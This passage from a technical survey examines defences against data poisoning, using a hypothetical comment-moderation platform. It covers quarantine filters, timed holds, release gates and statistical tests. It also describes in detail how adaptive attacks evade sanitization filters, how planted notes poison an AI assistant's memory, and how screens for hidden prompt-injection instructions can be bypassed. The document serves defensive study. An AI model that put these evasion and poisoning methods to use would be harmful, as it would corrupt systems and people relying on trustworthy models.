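The experiment compared it with three other filters on attacks that alter pictures but leave their labels correct. Deep k-NN looks for disagreement with neighbours. Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how likely they are to be clean, and in this test the 1,000 lowest were discarded. EPIC drops pictures whose effect on training is unlike that of the others. Two of the attacks were bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned pictures in feature space, and gradient matching, which designs pictures to push training in the adversary's direction. The figures below follow from the average counts at the middle strength of attack, with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000:

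| Filter | Attack | Quarantine rate | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Bullseye polytope | 1.7% | 99% | 60% |
| SAGE | Gradient matching | 1.8% | 96% | 54% |
| Deep k-NN | Bullseye polytope | 0.7% | 35% | 48% |
| Deep k-NN | Gradient matching | 0.5% | 8% | 17% |
| Meta-Sift | Bullseye polytope | 2.0% | 17% | 8% |
| Meta-Sift | Gradient matching | 2.0% | 10% | 5% |
| EPIC | Bullseye polytope | 18.5% | 96% | 5% |
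| EPIC | Gradient matching | 40.3% | 12% | 0.3% |

EPIC caught nearly all the poisoned pictures in one attack. In the other, it removed more than twice as much data but caught only 60 of the 500 poisoned pictures. Deleting the same share of the data, 40.3%, at random would have caught about 202.

SAGE did much better, but it had two confirmed examples of the attack, which the other filters lacked. An operator has such examples only after somebody has noticed the attack. When the experimenters picked SAGE's clean examples at random rather than taking the same number from each class, it removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of a few hundred. Pictures from a class with no clean example in the trusted set may have looked more like the known poison than like any of the clean examples.

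A trusted set is useful only if it is clean. *SAGE* cites a finding by Zeng and colleagues, who developed Meta-Sift, that five defences of this type failed even when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned picture among 100 made one of them worse than a random choice. Checking by eye may not prevent this, since 48 professional annotators in the same work missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures that had altered content and correct labels. False labels on comments should be easier to notice, because a moderator who reads a threat labelled "harmless" can see the mistake.

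### Sources and copies

Provenance rules select records by their source. If the platform accepts at most five labels per source in each batch, it holds back 1,500 of the 2,000 false labels from the adversary's 100 accounts, a catch rate of 75%. The cap catches nothing if the adversary spreads its labels over enough accounts. It also holds back honest labels if a few experienced moderators supply most of them. The remaining 500 false labels could still provide 50 for each of ten targets, which was usually enough in Yang and colleagues' malware tests.

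A limit on near-duplicates similarly keeps only a few copies of almost identical records. It can catch an adversary who posts the same threat 200 times, but it also holds back honest repetition, such as widely shared jokes. Li and colleagues used a related measure, the share of the collection that contains a record's most common short phrase. With a cut-off that flagged 5% of clean examples, this measure alone caught every poisoned example in one attack, 58% in a second, 28% in a third, and almost none in two others. The first three attacks repeated the adversary's chosen text, while the last two used plausible, varied captions.

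A softer rule ranks doubtful sources lower without excluding them. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested such a rule on the memory of an AI assistant, using software from Karunanidhi's own company. The assistant saves notes and retrieves the most relevant ones when it answers a question. This differs from training data, but in both cases outsiders can plant records that a system will later rely on. The software ranked notes by a sum:

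score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the source (plus smaller terms)

A note from an untrusted source got a trust score of 0, and one from the user's own conversation got 0.7. An untrusted note could still rank higher if it was more similar to the question by at least 0.7 × b / a, which was 0.175 with the default weights. The false notes used the wording of expected questions and had a similarity advantage of 0.32. They reduced the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%, and the default rule raised it only to 31.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

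Karunanidhi then increased the weight on trust until the margin was 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. But the same setting also suppressed genuine information from untrusted sources. In a test without poison, where the notes containing the answers came from such sources, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. A platform could make the same mistake by holding back everything from new accounts, especially if those accounts are the first to report a new kind of abuse. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of untrusted notes among those retrieved, but has not built or tested this.

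### Holding everything for a fixed time

An operator can also hold back all recent data, however innocent it looks. The reasoning comes from Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), who describe an attack by its timing instead of the number of poisoned records. Measured in weeks, their two quantities are

earliness = last week of data collection − week of the first poisoned record + 1

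duration = week of the last poisoned record − week of the first poisoned record + 1

If the platform collects data up to week 30 and the adversary was active from week 24 to week 26, the attack has an earliness of seven weeks and a duration of three. If the platform trains only on data that is at least seven weeks old, its newest records come from week 23, so the training data contains no poison, however many records the adversary sent. In general, a hold of h weeks keeps out any attack with an earliness of h or less. A four-week hold would not help here, because the training data would run to week 26 and include the whole attack.

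This works only if the adversary cannot choose the timestamps, as Wang and Feizi assume. An arrival time recorded by the platform meets this condition, but a creation date stored in an uploaded file may not. For false votes, the platform has to use the date of the vote. Otherwise an adversary could relabel a comment from last year, and the hold would let the new label through.

A hold by itself only postpones the harm. The false votes from week 24 enter training seven weeks later unless the platform has meanwhile closed the accounts, received honest reports or rescanned the files. A hold is also weak against patient attackers. In the slow-stream example, which adds 100 false labels a week for 20 weeks, a four-week hold keeps out only the newest 400 of the 2,000 labels at the end.

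Holding back recent data leaves a detector untrained on the latest abuse. Wang and Feizi built their benchmark from about 192,000 news headlines published between 2012 and 2017, and most of the 41 news categories appear in only some of the months. A classifier trained only on data at least several months old would therefore encounter categories that were missing from its training data. Their defence avoids a complete hold by training a separate classifier for each period and combining the votes of the latest ones, so that recent data can influence only some of the votes.

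### A high catch rate and a successful attack

The metrics so far describe only what the filter removed. Li and colleagues separately report the effect on the retrained model. Their filter, TraceGuard, combines six measures, including how common a phrase is and whether similar pictures have similar captions. Across 19 attacks, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and removed 5.4% of the clean data. Against models retrained on the remaining data, 17 of the attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time.

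One of the exceptions was ToxicTextCLIP. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of its poison, yet the success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained new models after removing different sets of examples:

| Removed before training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard caught | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |
| Everything TraceGuard selected, clean or poisoned | 91.7% |
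| The same number of randomly chosen clean examples | 94.4% |

The small part of the poison that the filter missed was enough for the attack to succeed. Removing clean data may have made things worse, perhaps because fewer clean examples remained to counteract the poison. Each figure comes from a single model, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 79.0% and 1.6% is too large for that. A residual poison figure close to zero can therefore be misleading when the adversary needs only a few records.

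An attack also seems to fail sometimes when the filter catches little of the poison. In the gradient-matching test, Deep k-NN caught only 8% of the poison, but the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. This result is suspicious, because the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 90.1%, and losing 0.5% of the pictures should hardly have that effect. Something else in the training may have differed between the runs with and without a filter. If so, the filter may have contributed little to the drop in the attack's success rate.

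Comparing a filter with random deletion of the same number of records, while keeping training otherwise the same, helps show whether the filter's benefit comes from which records it removes. Li and colleagues made this comparison for three attacks, with three models per condition. One attack succeeded 88.7% of the time without a filter, 88.8% after random deletion and 4.2% after filtering with TraceGuard, so the improvement came from TraceGuard's choice of records.

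A good ranking score is no substitute for retraining either. In the dog attack, Confident Learning, a published method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-centre filter (0.959 against 0.951). Dey and Islam used each method to delete 2,728 pictures, then retrained the classifier. The attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-centre filter. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but quarantine uses only the top of it, where Confident Learning had placed fewer of the poisoned pictures.

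### The same filter against another attack

Karunanidhi's software also screens notes before it saves them, using fixed rules followed by a language model. The screen caught 83.2% of 250 texts with hidden instructions meant to hijack the assistant, and it flagged 3.5% of a set of harmless texts chosen to look suspicious. The paper's abstract gives 1.5% for the harmless texts, but that figure is for a version without the language model, and that version caught only 62% of the texts with hidden instructions. The full screen stopped none of the 360 false notes, such as one giving the wrong number of playlists in the user's music account.

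The false notes contained no instructions, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from true ones. The screen would have needed the right number to reject the note about playlists. A filter that uses only the text of a comment has the same problem with label flips, because the adversary leaves the text unchanged. To catch them, the filter has to compare the text with the label or with something outside the record.

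Even the success against hidden instructions depended on the examples used. Without the language model, the screen caught 155 of the 250 texts, all because they contained strings that looked like passwords or keys. The rules written to find hidden instructions caught none. An adversary using the same kind of attack without asking for passwords might have evaded these rules every time.

A catch rate therefore applies only to a particular filter and a particular attack, including the amount of poison. Li and colleagues varied the amount in one attack, and TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried between zero and 5%. The platform's 60% catch rate applies to 2,000 false labels on abusive comments at a quarantine rate of 5%. That result is no reason to expect the filter to catch 120 out of 200 false labels, or any of the records in a backdoor attack.

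## What can validation of the retrained detector catch?

Some poisoned data usually gets past quarantine, so the platform has to test the retrained detector before release. It can also run simpler tests on the training data. These take less compute because they require no training, but they check for different faults.

### Checks on the data

A data check compares a batch of records either with a fixed description of what the data should look like or with an earlier batch. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a review, calls these single-batch and inter-batch validation. On the comment platform, single-batch validation would reject a record with no timestamp or with a label other than "abusive" or "harmless". Inter-batch validation would flag the change if the share of abusive comments halved from one week to the next.

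*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) described an early automated system from Google that hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. Amazon, Databricks and Google now offer such checks to their cloud customers, according to *PrismaDV* (2026), but engineers often write them one column at a time, so they typically cover only part of a table. One engineer interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) wrote tests that halt the pipeline when data quality falls below a threshold.

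These systems are good at finding accidents, such as a missing column or a feature that changes from 1 and 0 to "true" and "false". Flipped labels pass checks of format and range, but they may show up in the share of comments given each label. In a normal week, the platform labels 2,500 of 25,000 comments "abusive", or 10%. The burst of 2,000 false labels described earlier would cut that share to 2%, which is hard to miss. The slow stream of 100 a week would cut it to 9.6%. Chance alone moves the weekly share by about 0.2 points, and real changes in what people post probably move it more, so few operators would stop a release over a 0.4-point drop.

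Data checks can therefore reveal a large, one-sided attack, which is usually meant to lower the detector's overall accuracy, but they will rarely reveal an attack on chosen targets. If the adversary needs ten false labels for each of ten targets, those 100 labels lower the share of comments labeled abusive in a month's 100,000 records from 10% to 9.9%. The checks also miss a backdoor unless its trigger breaks a format rule, as a string of invisible characters might.

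### Five checks on the detector

The most familiar check is the detector's overall score on a test set. An operator can also score the detector separately on subgroups, such as threats or spam, or test it on fixed known cases, like Bursztein's golden dataset. The operator can compare the new detector with the current one on the same records, or run a trial in which the new detector classifies live comments while the current detector's decisions still apply.

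| Check | General loss | Chosen targets | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Yes, if the test labels are right | Rarely | Only through side effects |
| Score by subgroup | Yes | If the targets dominate a tested group | Only through side effects |
| Fixed known cases | Usually | If a target is among the cases | If a case contains the trigger |
| Comparison with the current detector | Yes | If a target is among the records | If a record contains the trigger |
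| Trial run | Yes | If a target appears during the trial | If the trigger appears during the trial |

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports a general loss of accuracy in a poisoned fraud detector, from 97.2% to 74.5%. A test on a few hundred correctly labelled transactions would have revealed this loss in time to stop the detector's release.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release gate that combines several checks for a language model that trains on tasks it sets itself. The new version must do better than the current one on unseen tasks. Its accuracy may fall by at most five points on the test suite of any earlier release, and by at most two points on a fixed suite of general tasks. A check that nobody ran counts as failed, which is a sensible rule for any gate. But a two-point allowance on a set of 10,000 comments permits 200 extra errors,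 so such a check could miss an attack by the platform's adversary, who has only ten targets.

Comparing the retrained detector with the current one won't reveal poisoning if the adversary poisoned the current detector in an earlier round, because both detectors make the same mistakes.

In a trial run, the useful records are those on which the two detectors disagree. If they disagree on 1% of a week's comments, moderators have 250 to read. Reader reports cannot replace the moderators, because readers don't see what the current detector blocks. Some operators instead release the new model to a small share of users. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which describes a credit-scoring system, calls this a canary deployment. It produces real feedback, but the new model's errors affect real people. Neither method will catch an adversary who waits until the trial is over.

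If the damage appears only after release, the operator can go back to the old detector. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording everything a released model depends on, because restoring the model alone may not be enough. After poisoning, the false labels remain in the training data even when the operator restores the old detector, and the next retraining will use them again unless someone removes them.

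Operators should run the model checks on the detector as deployed, with its actual threshold and all the rules around it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) injected faults into a multi-stage filter that looks for hidden instructions in the requests AI systems send to other software. It gives the example of a correct model behind a release rule that never fires, a fault that no test of the model alone can reveal.

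### A test set from the corrupted stream

Many pipelines train on most of the latest data and test on the rest. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) warns that the held-out records probably contain the same corruption, so the retrained model still passes.

With random flips, it is easy to work out how misleading the test is. Let e be the detector's true error rate and r the share of test labels that are wrong, and suppose that the flips have nothing to do with the detector's mistakes. A correct verdict counts as an error if the label is wrong, which happens in (1 − e) × r of cases. A wrong verdict counts as an error only if the label is right, which happens in e × (1 − r) of cases. Adding them gives

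observed error = r + (1 − 2r) × e

With 5% of labels flipped, a detector with a true error rate of 2% appears to have an error rate of 6.8%. An operator who knows r can solve the equation for e, but even a small mistake in r changes the result. Someone who believed only 4% of the labels were wrong would calculate a true error rate of 3%.

Random flips also make it harder to tell two detectors apart, although the better one still scores better on average. True error rates of 2% and 3% are measured as about 6.8% and 7.7%, so the gap shrinks slightly while the random variation in each score grows.

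Systematic flips can reverse the order. Suppose the platform tests on 10,000 comments from its store, including 1,000 abusive ones, and that 200 of these have the adversary's "harmless" label. A sound detector misses a tenth of the abusive comments and flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it makes 190 real errors. It also flags 180 of the 200 mislabelled comments, and the test counts each of those correct verdicts as a false positive. A poisoned detector that has learned to pass all 200 gets credit for every one of them. If the two detectors treat all other comments alike, the results are:

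| Detector | True error rate | Error rate on the corrupted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Poisoned | 3.7% | 1.7% |

A gate that releases whichever detector scores better would choose the poisoned one.

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) found a similar problem in image classifiers that learn one task after another. The attack altered pictures in one task, and the operator could test only on that task's data. The poisoned classifiers had reasonable accuracy on the held-out part of this data but did much worse on clean pictures. For classifiers trained on unpoisoned data, the two scores were almost the same.

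A platform with a trusted set could use that gap as a warning. In the example above, the poisoned detector has an error rate of 1.7% on stored comments and 3.7% on correctly labelled ones. A gap could also appear because moderators picked unusually hard comments for the trusted set, so it helps to know how large it was in earlier rounds. The trusted set could also be poisoned.

### The limits of sample size

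Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which records happen to be in the test set. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of records)

For a detector with 97.4% accuracy on 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.16 points. In the antivirus-label attack by Yang and colleagues, the average F1 score fell by at most 0.15 points, and a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. The attack had too few targets to cause a larger drop. Misclassifying all 60 of them in a test set of about 48,000 files would have lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points.

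If an operator tests the old and new detectors on separate random samples, both scores vary, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.23 points. For a drop of 0.15 points to be twice the standard error, each sample would need about 90,000 records.

Very small acceptance tests are still in use. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) presents a system that detects faked medical images and revises parts of its own method. It tests each proposed change on 100 images and rejects the change if the number of correct verdicts falls by more than one. Suppose a change ruined the verdicts on a kind of image that makes up 1% of the pool and affected nothing else. About 74% of the time, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one such image, so the change would pass. The system also rejects a batch of changes if its accuracy on either class changes markedly, but damage this narrow might not trigger that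 check either.

Choosing among several candidates makes a small drop even harder to see. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of updates to clinical models, warns against using the same data to choose a candidate and estimate its gain. If a platform trained ten equally good detectors and their scores varied independently by 0.16 points, the best would look about 0.25 points better than it was. The bias would be smaller in practice, because the detectors share a test set and their scores would partly vary together. Testing the chosen detector on a fresh test set avoids this bias.

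### Judging both detectors on the same records

An operator can learn much more from 10,000 records by running both detectors on all of them. The comparison then depends only on the records that exactly one detector judges correctly. If neither detector is better, either is equally likely to be the correct one on each of these records, and an exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

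Suppose the current detector makes 260 errors and the new one 275, a drop in accuracy of 0.15 points. How convincing that is depends on how often they disagree:

| | Only the current detector is right | Only the new detector is right | Chance of a split at least this bad for the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors nearly alike | 20 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Detectors quite different | 115 | 100 | 17% |

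In the first case, the drop is almost certainly real, and a moderator can read the 20 comments in a few minutes. If most of them are threats against the same reporter, the operator learns much more than from the scores alone. In the second case, the same drop could well be chance, as it might be if the new detector used a different algorithm.

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied paired comparisons of this kind for intrusion detectors. Their simplest gate released the retrained detector if it did at least as well as the current one on a small balanced sample of labelled traffic, usually 32 or 64 records. In one early set-up, 23% of the releases it allowed made detection worse. They also tried an exact McNemar test, which requires evidence of improvement at the 5% level and is hard to pass with few records. If the two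 detectors disagree on fewer than five records, the new one cannot pass, and if they disagree on exactly five, it must be right on all of them.

A strict gate therefore blocks many harmless updates, while one that blocks only updates proven harmful accepts nearly every update when the sample is small. One of the gates that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues propose can also defer the decision. It keeps the current detector and collects more labelled records until the evidence favours accepting or rejecting the update, or until the gate reaches a limit on waiting.

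A retrained detector can also score worse for reasons unrelated to poison. In tests on three datasets, raising the training data for new detectors from 512 to 2,000 records per class increased balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points. All these gains exceed the 0.15-point drop. A quarantine filter that withholds a lot of clean data might therefore make a sound detector look poisoned, while a large batch of clean data could hide the harm from a few false labels. An offline experiment avoids this problem by comparing the retrained detector with the clean control run.

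Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested no poisoned detectors, and they say that their gate is no defence if somebody has manipulated the test records.

### Rare targets

Ten target comments among a month's 100,000 are 1 in 10,000. The chance that a random test set contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

where n is the number of records in the set. With 10,000 records the chance is 63%, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. If moderators needed a minute to check each label, that would be 500 hours of work. These figures also assume that the new detector misjudges every target. If it misjudges only half of them, the operator needs about 60,000 records to have the same chance of seeing an error.

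The operator can miss one such error even if the validation sample includes it. A detector with 97.4% accuracy makes about 780 errors on 30,000 records, and one more would barely change the score. A paired comparison helps because the operator needs to check only the verdicts that changed. It doesn't help if the target is a threat the adversary hasn't posted yet, since no sample of past comments can include it.

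### Subgroups and the need for a guess

Subgroup tests help when the targets resemble each other. In the earlier example, the adversary mislabelled 200 of 300 threats against reporters. Such threats make up 3% of abusive comments, so a test set with 1,000 abusive comments contains about 30 of them. Suppose the detector used to miss three of the 30 and now misses 21. Overall accuracy falls by 0.18 percentage points, about one standard error, but the false negative rate within the subgroup rises from 10% to 70%, which is far too much to be chance. The operator could also deliberately collect a few hundred of these threats instead of relying on a random sample.

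The operator has to think of this subgroup beforehand. A test of all threats together would dilute the damage, and a test by language or account age might miss it. Testing every group that comes to mind raises the number of false alarms. If each of 100 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound detector will set off five on average. Stricter limits reduce the false alarms but require more records in each group.

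Malware researchers already sort malware into families, which can serve as subgroups. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking each retrained detector family by family, which takes only a few samples from each. It reports that this method detected up to 99.23% of attacks aimed at whole families. The paper gives the same figure for the share of malware that the detector caught before the attack, so the 99.23% may not be an independent measure of the defence.

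The family test failed against Shapira and colleagues' attack. The attack adds a trigger to one malicious program and to harmless programs that resemble it, so that the detector learns to classify that program as harmless. The family test missed this because it uses other members of the family, which the detector still catches. The attack had to poison a large share of the training set, 7.5% on average, but Yang and colleagues have since made detectors misclassify single programs with much less poison.

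### Side effects of a backdoor

An operator who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can still look for its side effects. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) does this in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their data to the central server. After each round, a random group of devices tests the new model on their own data. Each device compares the model's errors in every class with those of recently accepted models, and votes to reject it if the errors have changed more than usual. On image classifiers, the method detected up to 100% of backdoored models and rejected fewer than 5% of clean ones, even though none of the voting devices had any pictures with the backdoor.

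This worked because the backdoor also changed the model's errors on ordinary pictures. A comment detector's errors might contain less information, because with only two classes it can make only two kinds of error. The tests also used an abrupt attack, in which a malicious device tries to replace the whole shared model in a single round. A small amount of poison in a training set may change the model's errors less.

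### Do acceptance tests reject poisoned models?

Few published experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to have put poisoned models through an acceptance test and counted the rejections. The closest, *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026), trained a small language model on a stream of claims, 30% of them false. A simulated judge, right 60% to 90% of the time, screened the claims first. After each group of 16 claims, a test checked whether the model's confidence had dropped on up to 200 unrelated facts it had already learned. If the drop was larger than training on clean data normally causes, the system undid the update.

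| Accuracy of the judge | Updates undone per run | False share of learned claims, with and without the test | New facts learned, with and without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.0%, 22.2% | 46%, 60% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 14.7%, 15.3% | 40%, 67% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 10.2%, 9.8% | 63%, 71% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3%, 5.3% | 79%, 80% |

With the 70% judge, the test undid more than half of the roughly 72 updates in each run, but the share of false claims among those the model learned hardly changed, because each rejected update removed true claims as well as false ones. The model learned 20% of the false claims instead of 31%, but only because it learned less of everything.

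Metales and Grabenheinrich had meant the test to be their main safety check. They think it failed because a lie about one fact barely affects how the model treats other facts. They did not try testing facts closely related to each new claim, which might have worked better. The same probably applies to a detector's fixed set of known cases. If none resembles the target, the detector can pass them all and still be wrong about the target.

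An earlier version of their test, which they had not adjusted for the normal effects of learning, undid over half the updates even when the stream contained no lies. An experiment therefore has to measure how often a gate rejects clean detectors as well as poisoned ones. *Pick your Poison* (2023) sets this up as a game in which the experimenter trains one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, then tosses a coin to decide which to give the defender, along with a few trusted samples. The defender has to say whether the model is poisoned, and would be right half the time by guessing.

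For the comment platform, the experimenter could retrain 20 detectors on clean data and 20 for each type of attack, with different random seeds, and pass them through the same gate. Twenty of each is enough to show that a gate usually fails, but not to estimate its error rates precisely. If the gate accepts all 20 clean detectors, its true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 14%.

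## Do the defences still work when the adversary knows them?

Most of the filters and release tests described so far were evaluated against attacks not designed to evade them. Such an evaluation measures how often poisoned records happen to have the trace the filter looks for. It doesn't show whether an adversary could remove the trace and still do harm.

Suppose the comment platform holds back any comment whose label differs from those of at least 14 of its 20 nearest neighbours. An adversary who doesn't know this rule relabels 200 clear threats as harmless. Nearly all the neighbours of a clear threat are labelled "abusive", so the filter might catch 190 of the 200 (95%). An adversary who knows the rule and has the data can check the neighbours first and relabel 200 comments whose false labels would differ from those of at most 13 neighbours. The same filter then catches almost none of them.

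An adversary that knows the defence can still corrupt the borderline jokes, but it can no longer corrupt most of the clear threats. A filter therefore helps against an informed adversary only if the trace it detects is hard to remove without also removing the harm. Account age is a poor trace because an adversary can wait until its accounts are old enough. An adaptive evaluation tests this directly. The experimenter holds the defence fixed and designs an attack to get past it.

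### One attack against five filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common types of filter against an adversary who knew them. The filters defeated every existing attack tested, so an operator who had tried only those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

The detectors were linear SVMs. One was trained on 4,137 Enron emails to recognise spam, and another on 25,000 IMDB film reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable ones. The adversary could add records equal to 3% of the clean data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews. It chose both their content and their labels, so it had more control than an adversary who can only flip labels. It aimed to reduce overall accuracy.

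Each filter scored all the records and removed the most suspicious 5% of each class:

| Filter | What makes a record suspicious |
|---|---|
| L2 | It lies far from the centre of its class |
| Slab | It lies far from the centre of its class, measured only along the line between the two centres |
| Loss | A detector trained on all the data fits it badly |
| SVD | The main patterns in the data leave much of it unexplained |
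| k-NN | Even its five nearest neighbours are not all close |

Removing 5% would have been enough to catch all the poison if it was spread over the classes in proportion to their size.

Koh and colleagues added the filter as a further condition to the two-level problem of finding the most harmful poison:

choose P to maximise Loss(w(P), T)

where P has at most B records, and each of them scores below the filter's cut-off

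P is the set of added records, w(P) is the detector trained on the clean data plus P, and T is the test set. In this formulation, a filter limits which records the adversary may use, and several filters together leave only the records that pass all of them. If some of those records can still do a lot of harm, the filters have only narrowed the adversary's choice.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for realistic amounts of data. To simplify it, the researchers assumed that the filter would remove no clean records, and they calculated the class centres from clean data alone, since 3% of poison barely moves them. They then tried three approximate methods:

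- The influence attack estimates how a small change to a poisoned record would alter the trained detector, and keeps making changes that increase the error.
- The KKT attack starts from the result. It picks a bad detector that the adversary would like the operator to end up with, then looks for permitted records that would make training produce it. The name refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that the solution to such a training problem must satisfy.
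- The min-max attack substitutes the loss on the training data for the loss on the test set. Training then tries to lower the same quantity that the adversary tries to raise, and this kind of contest is much easier to solve.

Grouping the poisoned records helped them pass the filters. Records placed close together are one another's neighbours, so the k-NN filter does not treat them as isolated. A detector also tends to fit a cluster more closely than a single odd record, which lowers the cluster's loss. Koh and colleagues proved that this grouping need not weaken the attack. For SVMs and logistic regression with two classes, poison made up of copies of just two distinct records, one per class, can produce any detector that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof assumes the filter's boundary stays fixed and the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning it has no dents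 or holes.

"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tests each filter separately on the same poisoned data and judges an attack by its result against the filter that resisted it best. By that measure, the strongest attack raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on spam detection and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

The clearest evidence that an attack does more damage when it is designed for a filter comes from comparing two versions of the min-max attack. The older version accounted for the L2 and slab filters but not the loss filter, and the loss filter limited the spam error to 10.0%. The new version also required the poison to have a low loss under the bad detector the adversary was aiming for, and the error was at least 23.7% with any of the five filters.

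The attacks worked better on some datasets than on others. The influence attack barely changed the error in telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and raised it from 1% to 8% in telling pictures of dogs from fish. Earlier work had already proved limits on the possible harm for these two datasets. Koh and colleagues suspect that the spam and review data are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open. They tested only linear models, and their methods rely on training that reaches the single best solution, which neural network training generally doesn't do.

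### Taking knowledge away

In the main experiments, the adversary had the clean training set, the test set and the details of the training procedure, and designed its records to pass all five filters. The researchers then removed some of this knowledge. When the adversary did not have the test set, it used the training data in its place. The table gives the error rates on spam, which was 3% before the attack, and the time each attack took to reach 17% in the main experiment:

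| Attack | Test set known | Test set unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

Not knowing the test set cost the min-max attack about a quarter of the error it had added and the influence attack about half.

The adversary could also misjudge how much regularisation the operator uses. Regularisation penalises large weights and so stops a detector from depending too heavily on a few features. When the operator used a tenth of the amount the adversary expected, the influence attack caused less than 10% error against the L2 filter, while the min-max attack still caused 22%. Increasing regularisation as a defence generally raised the error against the L2 filter, because the detector became less able to fit the clean and the poisoned records at the same time.

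When the operator trained the detector with a different algorithm or loss function from the one the adversary assumed, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the harm. The loss filter's decisions depend on the detector the operator trains, so an adversary who is wrong about the detector will misjudge which records pass.

In all of these tests, the adversary knew about the five filters, and it might have done worse against a different kind. But it did not need to know which of the five the operator had chosen, because the same poison passed them all. Keeping that choice secret would therefore not have stopped the attack.

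### Harm against detectability

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) studied attacks that maximise damage without regard to detection. The poisoned records were so unlike genuine ones that an outlier filter removed much of the harm. Label flips did less damage to an unprotected classifier but were much harder to detect, because the content of each record was genuine. When the filter was in place, label flips did more damage than the attacks designed to maximise it.

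These "optimal" attacks assumed perfect knowledge of the data and the training method but did not account for the filter. A defence said to have withstood an adversary with perfect knowledge may therefore have faced one who did not know about the defence.

The trade-off between harm and detectability can be written roughly as

harm after filtering ≈ records sent × share that passes × harm per record

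Suppose a conspicuous poisoned record does 10 units of harm and a filter stops 95% of such records, while an inconspicuous one does 2 units and the filter stops 20%. Without the filter, 100 conspicuous records do 1,000 units of harm and 100 inconspicuous ones do 200. With the filter, they do 50 and 160. The effects of real poisoned records don't simply add up, but the example shows why adding a filter can reverse a ranking of attacks.

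Koh and colleagues also tested label flips, with a result that seems to contradict this. They adapted ALFA, the label-flip attack, to add mislabelled copies of test emails, and used only the L2 filter. With 3% poison, the error rose by about two percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for their own attacks. The two findings can both be true, because an adversary who ignores the filter may do worse than one who flips labels, while one who controls the content of records and designs it to pass the filter can do better than either. Someone who can only vote on other people's comments cannot design records in this way. The 24% error on spam is therefore more relevant to the comment platform if the adversary also writes the comments.

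Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, made the trade-off adjustable. They studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, rather than a class. Their adversary maximises

α × harm − (1 − α) × risk of detection

with each part scaled so that neither swamps the other. At α = 1 it cares only about harm, and at α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. The risk of detection depends on how far the poisoned records lie from the predictions of a model trained on clean data. The adversary knows the data and the model but not which defence the operator uses, or even whether there is one.

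They tested this on four datasets, with poison making up between 0% and 45% of the training data and ten random splits for each result. They measured each defence by its gain:

gain = (error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence

If the error is 0.20 without a defence and 0.25 with it, the gain is −25%, and the operator would have been better off without the defence. As α fell, the attack did less harm to an unprotected model, but at α = 0.1 most of the published defences had a negative gain. One of them, TRIM, trains only on the records that the model fits best. In a small artificial example, it discarded genuine records and kept all the poison, because the poison was closer to the model's predictions than some of the genuine records were.

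The size of the quarantine may explain part of these losses. The experimenters set the defences to reject 40% of the data because they were testing up to 45% poison. If only 10% is poisoned, a filter that rejects 40% must remove at least a third of the clean records, even if it catches all the poison. Removing 40% at random would have shown how much of the damage came from having less data. The amounts of poison are far above the 2% on the comment platform. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify them by citing factory sensors, where an adversary who can compromise one device can often compromise many of the same make.

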